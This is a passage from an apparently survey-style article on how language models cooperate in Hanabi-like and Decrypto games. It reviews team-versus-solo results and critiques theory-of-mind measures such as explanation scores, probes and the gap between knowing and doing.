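*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) combines open talk with restrictions like those in Hanabi. Three agents have to defuse a bomb. One can see it but cannot hear, another has the manual but can communicate only with hand emoji, and the third can cut the wires but cannot see. The team has to decide what the emoji mean while time runs down.

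GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when it worked alone with all the information and the wire cutters, but only 41% as a team of three. In the basic version of one puzzle type, which required cutting the right wire at the right moment as a light changed colour every round, the single agent always succeeded and the team succeeded 28% of the time. In the basic version of another, which required remembering an earlier series of flashes, both scored 44%. Because the single agent did no better on that puzzle, the team's low score is not evidence of a cooperation problem.

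The seven models' team scores ranged from 20% to 86%, but these differences don't reflect cooperative skill alone, because three models ran with extended reasoning turned off to save money. One of them, Qwen-3.8-Flash, rose from 20% to 60% when the researchers turned on extended reasoning without a limit.

### Teams that match or beat a single agent

Models sometimes do better in teams than alone. *TeamBench* (2026) compared 13 models working alone and in teams with separate roles. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 37.8% in a team and 35.6% alone. Several models that were weaker alone gained much more, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which improved by 20 points.

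How a team is organised also affects its score. *Relic* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent completed 26, an ordinary pair completed 13, and a pair using the Relic system completed 28. The Relic pair's two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but its improvement over the ordinary pair is large. A gap between solo and team scores can therefore reflect how the team is organised as well as the model's ability to cooperate.

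In *Multi-agent LLM coordination in a Pokémon 2v2 environment*, Grabner (2026) had two copies of Qwen3.8-27B fight as partners against a simple program. They won 64% of battles when they could talk freely, 52% with one message each per turn and 42% without talking. A single copy that controlled both Pokémon won 54%. Grabner attributes the pair's advantage over the single copy to the conversation itself. But the talking pair also processed more than twice as much text per battle (978,000 tokens against 450,000). The single copy might have done better with more chances to reconsider its moves, so a fair comparison would give it the same amount of computation.

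## Do these games test reasoning about other minds?

When Ben worked out why Ann had told him about his red card, he used theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and intend. Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for AI largely because people seem to rely on this ability to play it. They give the example of a driver who comes up behind a line of stopped cars and can't see anyone crossing the road, but can infer that there is a pedestrian by asking why the other drivers stopped.

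Bard and colleagues' main evidence that people reason about their teammates in Hanabi is that beginners give and understand helpful hints in their first game, before they have had time to learn a code. They also point to guides by experienced players, which often justify a convention by explaining what a teammate must have been thinking. They wrote that the role of theory of mind is hard to quantify and hoped that work on the challenge would clarify it, so they stopped short of concluding that an agent that plays well with strangers must reason about them.

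### High scores without a model of the partner

The hat code shows that a team can score almost perfectly in self-play without reasoning about other minds. The programmer had to think about which players can see which cards, but the program only does arithmetic. The code is useless with a partner who hasn't learned it, so it doesn't refute the claim about strangers.

The high-entropy agents are a more serious problem for that claim. Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the cross-play gap in two-player Hanabi by adding randomness to a standard training method, without giving the agents a component for modelling partners. A defender of the claim can reply that partners from different training runs of the same program are not really strangers, and that the same method left a large gap in Yōkai.

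Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Ramesh and colleagues treat the gap between language models and strong human players as initial evidence that models lag behind people on tasks that require theory of mind. But the models' scores also reflect mistakes about the rules, which a model can make whether or not it understands its teammates.

### Could an agent learn a partner model implicitly?

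A network might learn to represent its partner's beliefs because doing so raises the score, even if nobody designed it to. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) investigates whether agents can learn to take another agent's perspective, one part of theory of mind, through reinforcement learning. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes rewarding agents directly for predicting each other's beliefs.

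Muglich and colleagues showed that a network can learn to interpret the play of unfamiliar partners. They trained networks to guess cards, then tested them on games played by an agent that was not used in training. The networks guessed far better than grounded information alone would allow, and almost as well as a network trained on that agent's own games.

This shows that a partner's moves contain the information, but not that an ordinary playing agent extracts it. Muglich and colleagues trained these networks to predict cards, and they note that the game's score is often too weak a signal to teach an agent a detailed picture of what is hidden. Their networks, like the probes that researchers used in Yōkai, also predict the cards rather than what a partner believes about them.

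The finesse would allow a better test, because it involves a false belief. Ben can see that Cara holds the red 2, but he expects her to think it is the white 2. Researchers could train a probe on Ben's network to predict what Cara believes about her card. If the probe predicted "white 2" in new positions of this kind, the network would probably contain information about Cara's belief as well as about the card.

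They would then need to check that Ben's network uses this information. If they altered the network so that the probe gave "red 2", Ben should stop expecting Cara to make a mistake and stop rushing to play his newest card. His play should also change if Cara were replaced by a partner who never acts on partial information. An agent that had memorised a response to this pattern of hints would still play the newest card.

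Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a definition of reasoning about other minds should not require an explicit model, because reinforcement learning methods with and without one can represent the same behaviour. They argue that the definition should concern what an agent can do, and propose testing whether it adapts sensibly to the particular partner it meets. Players using the hat code fail this test because they treat every partner alike. Cross-play between high-entropy agents can't show whether an agent adapts, because the partners play so similarly that there is little to adapt to.

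### Asking models to explain their hints

Language models can state their reasons in words, which gives researchers another way to study their reasoning. *LLM-Hanabi* tested 14 models in five-player games, with 30 to 50 games per model. Each hint produces three statements:

- The player giving the hint states the reason for it.
- The same player predicts how the receiver will understand it.
- The receiver states why they think the other player gave it.

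Suppose Ann tells Ben which of his cards are 1s. She might write that she wants him to play his newest card, and predict that he will understand this. If Ben writes that she wants him to save the card for later, he has misunderstood her reason, and her prediction was wrong.

After the game, another language model compares the statements. The first-order score measures how well the receiver's interpretation matches the hinter's stated reason. The second-order score measures how well the hinter's prediction matches that interpretation. The table gives results for five of the models, with game scores converted to Hanabi's usual scale.

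| Model | Game score (out of 25) | First-order score (out of 100) | Second-order score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 62.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.9 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 | 87.1 | 68.3 |

Every model's first-order score was higher than its second-order score. Across the 14 models, game scores correlated at 0.76 with first-order scores and 0.58 with second-order scores. *LLM-Hanabi* concludes that interpreting a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret one's own.

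The evidence for that ranking is weak. With 14 models, a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.11. Several of the models are also closely related, so they provide less information than 14 unrelated models would.

General ability could also explain both correlations. A more capable model is likely to make fewer mistakes about the rules, keep better track of the cards and write clearer explanations. Its game and explanation scores would then rise together even if understanding its partner contributed nothing to its play. For the same reason, scores on an unrelated mathematics test might also correlate with the game scores.

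Some models don't fit the overall pattern. Llama-3.3-70B interpreted hints much better than Qwen3-30B, but Qwen3-30B scored almost three times as many points. Researchers could control for general ability by comparing hints within one model's games. If understanding matters, the receiver should make better moves after interpreting a hint correctly than after misreading a similar one.

The explanation scores also have weaknesses. Copies of one model playing together may write similar explanations because they share habits of expression, and a vague reason such as "to help him play a card" is easy to match. The stated reason may also not be why the model chose the hint.

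*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses six Hanabi positions that each have one best answer, so the test does not rely on explanations. Five require first-order reasoning, such as recognising that a partner is about to discard a card the team needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash got these right every time. The sixth is based on the finesse and requires the player to consider what a partner thinks the player knows. Gemini got it right about 20% of the time.

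That result concerns a single position, and the correct answer was to wait, which Hanabi doesn't allow on a player's turn. The answers were also unstable. Llama 3.1 70B was right in all 20 trials without help, but in only two of 20 when it was also given a ranked list that recommended the correct answer. A model that understood the position should not have abandoned the correct answer when the list recommended it.

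In full games, teams of models given shared conventions had the best average, 6.4 points, compared with 4.2 for teams given neither conventions nor other aids. But the higher figure comes from only five games, and a related version averaged 3.9 over 12. If the gain is real, it came from conventions the models were given, which reduce the need to work out a partner's intentions.

### Psychology tasks in a word game

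*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a game that requires little besides language and reasoning about others. In Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each. Bob and an opponent, Eve, separately guess the code, and then everyone learns the answer. Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or two correct guesses by Eve, and win if they survive eight turns.

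Suppose keyword 3 is "thunder". "Lightning" is an easy hint for Bob, but if Alice later uses "Zeus", Eve may realise that both hints refer to storms and so to digit 3. Alice needs hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't, so she has to keep track of what each of them knows.

Even so, a good score doesn't prove that a team reasons about other minds. Lupu and colleagues wrote simple programs that choose and interpret hints by measuring how closely words are related. Two programs that use the same measure interpret each other's hints perfectly, as players who share the hat code do, but programs with different measures can fail badly. For example, one program might hint at "fire" with "oil", which it ranks as the 50th-closest word to "fire", while the other doesn't rank "oil" among the 1,000 closest.

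The researchers therefore added three tasks based on experiments with children. Two come from the Smarties task, in which a child opens a sweets box and finds pencils inside. The experimenter then asks what the child had expected to find, and what another child who hasn't looked inside would expect. Young children often answer "pencils" to both.

In the Decrypto version, a model playing Eve first guesses the keywords. The researchers then reveal the real keywords and ask, in separate conversations, what she had thought they were and what a second eavesdropper would think they are. They count only the turns on which Eve's original guess was wrong. An answer passes the weak test if it differs from the real keywords, which Eve could not have known. It passes the strong test only if it matches her original guess.

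The third task comes from Piaget's three-mountains experiment, in which children work out what a scene looks like from another position. In this task, Alice gives hints, then predicts which code Eve will guess.

Most models did well on the weak tests. Llama 3.1-70B, released in 2024, slightly outscored newer reasoning models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model passed the strong tests more than 10% of the time. However, those tests are very demanding because a model has to reproduce a wrong guess that it can't see. There is also no human result for comparison.

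In the third task, every model except Llama predicted that Eve would guess the code on nearly every turn, but she did so on about 52% of turns. These models made this prediction even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and a 1 in 24 chance of guessing correctly. They seem to have answered from their own knowledge of the keywords, even when the prompt stressed that Eve didn't know them.

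Llama nevertheless predicted Eve's exact guess less accurately than the others. This is possible because a model that always names the real code is right whenever Eve guesses correctly, so it scores about 52% without considering her point of view. Llama's advantage on this task therefore depends on the measure.

Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with models as Bob, using the human Alices' hints.

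| Player in Bob's seat | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3% | 4.7 |

The human win rate comes from only four games. The replays also put the models at a disadvantage, because Alice had chosen her later hints after seeing how her human partner responded to the earlier ones. Still, Claude understood people's hints much better than Llama, despite doing slightly worse on the weak tests. A version of Llama 3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind questions did slightly worse than the original in both Bob's and Eve's seats.

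These models are well over a year old, so the results don't show how current models would perform. Lupu and colleagues also warn against treating a high Decrypto score as proof of general theory of mind, since the game doesn't test whether a model can infer intentions or understand emotions.

### Describing beliefs and acting on them

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that behaviour. People who can predict a partner's next move normally use the prediction, so psychologists can often test the first ability and assume the second. This assumption fails in language models, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the failure as a gap between knowing and doing.

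Riemer and colleagues demonstrated the gap with 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured how many points per round a model fell short of the best possible score. Random play falls short by 1 point on average.

LLAMA-2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves but didn't act on those predictions. It fell short by 0.97 points per round, about the same as random play. A version of Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted only 63.7% of the moves but fell short by just 0.07 points per round. It could have done this by noticing which of its own moves kept winning, without accurately predicting its opponent's.

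The same gap appeared in a game where players benefit from coordinating. Another model, Mixtral, predicted 97% of its partner's moves but lost about ten times as many points as a simple learning program. Even perfect predictions were not enough in Rock, Paper, Scissors, where LLAMA-3 70B still did worse than the simple program when the researchers told it exactly what its opponent would do next.

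Qwen's success had limits too. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it fell short by 0.91 points per round against an opponent whose moves depended on the previous round. An agent can respond well to one very simple partner and still adapt poorly in general.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) shows that accurate beliefs can be harmful even when a program acts on them consistently. In its four-player version of Hanabi, each player follows one of two conventions. Under the first, a colour hint means "play the newest card I point out" and a rank hint means "keep these cards". The second reverses these meanings. A player giving a hint must use the receiver's convention. A team that knows everyone's convention averages 18 to 20 points, while a team that gives only hints that are safe under both conventions averages 11 to 13.

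Language models read a record of the first two rounds and judged which convention each player followed. A program then chose hints based on the models' answers. Suppose the team gains 1 point by acting on a correct belief and loses L points by acting on a wrong one. Acting on the beliefs then raises the team's score on average only if the share that are correct is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 67% if a mistake loses 2 points and 83% if it loses 5. In the simulated games, the threshold rose from 62% when the team had five lives to 85% when it had one.

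Those thresholds assume that players make mistakes independently. If one player misreads Ben's convention, another can still give him the hint that saves an important card, unless everyone misreads it in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11% of the players for whom it had evidence. Three copies all misread the same player 9% of the time, compared with about 0.15% if their errors had been independent.

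As a result, a model can be accurate enough by the usual standard and still lower its team's score. Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 79% of conventions correctly, which would have been enough to help a team with two lives if their errors had been independent. Instead, the team scored lower than if it had ignored the models and given only safe hints.
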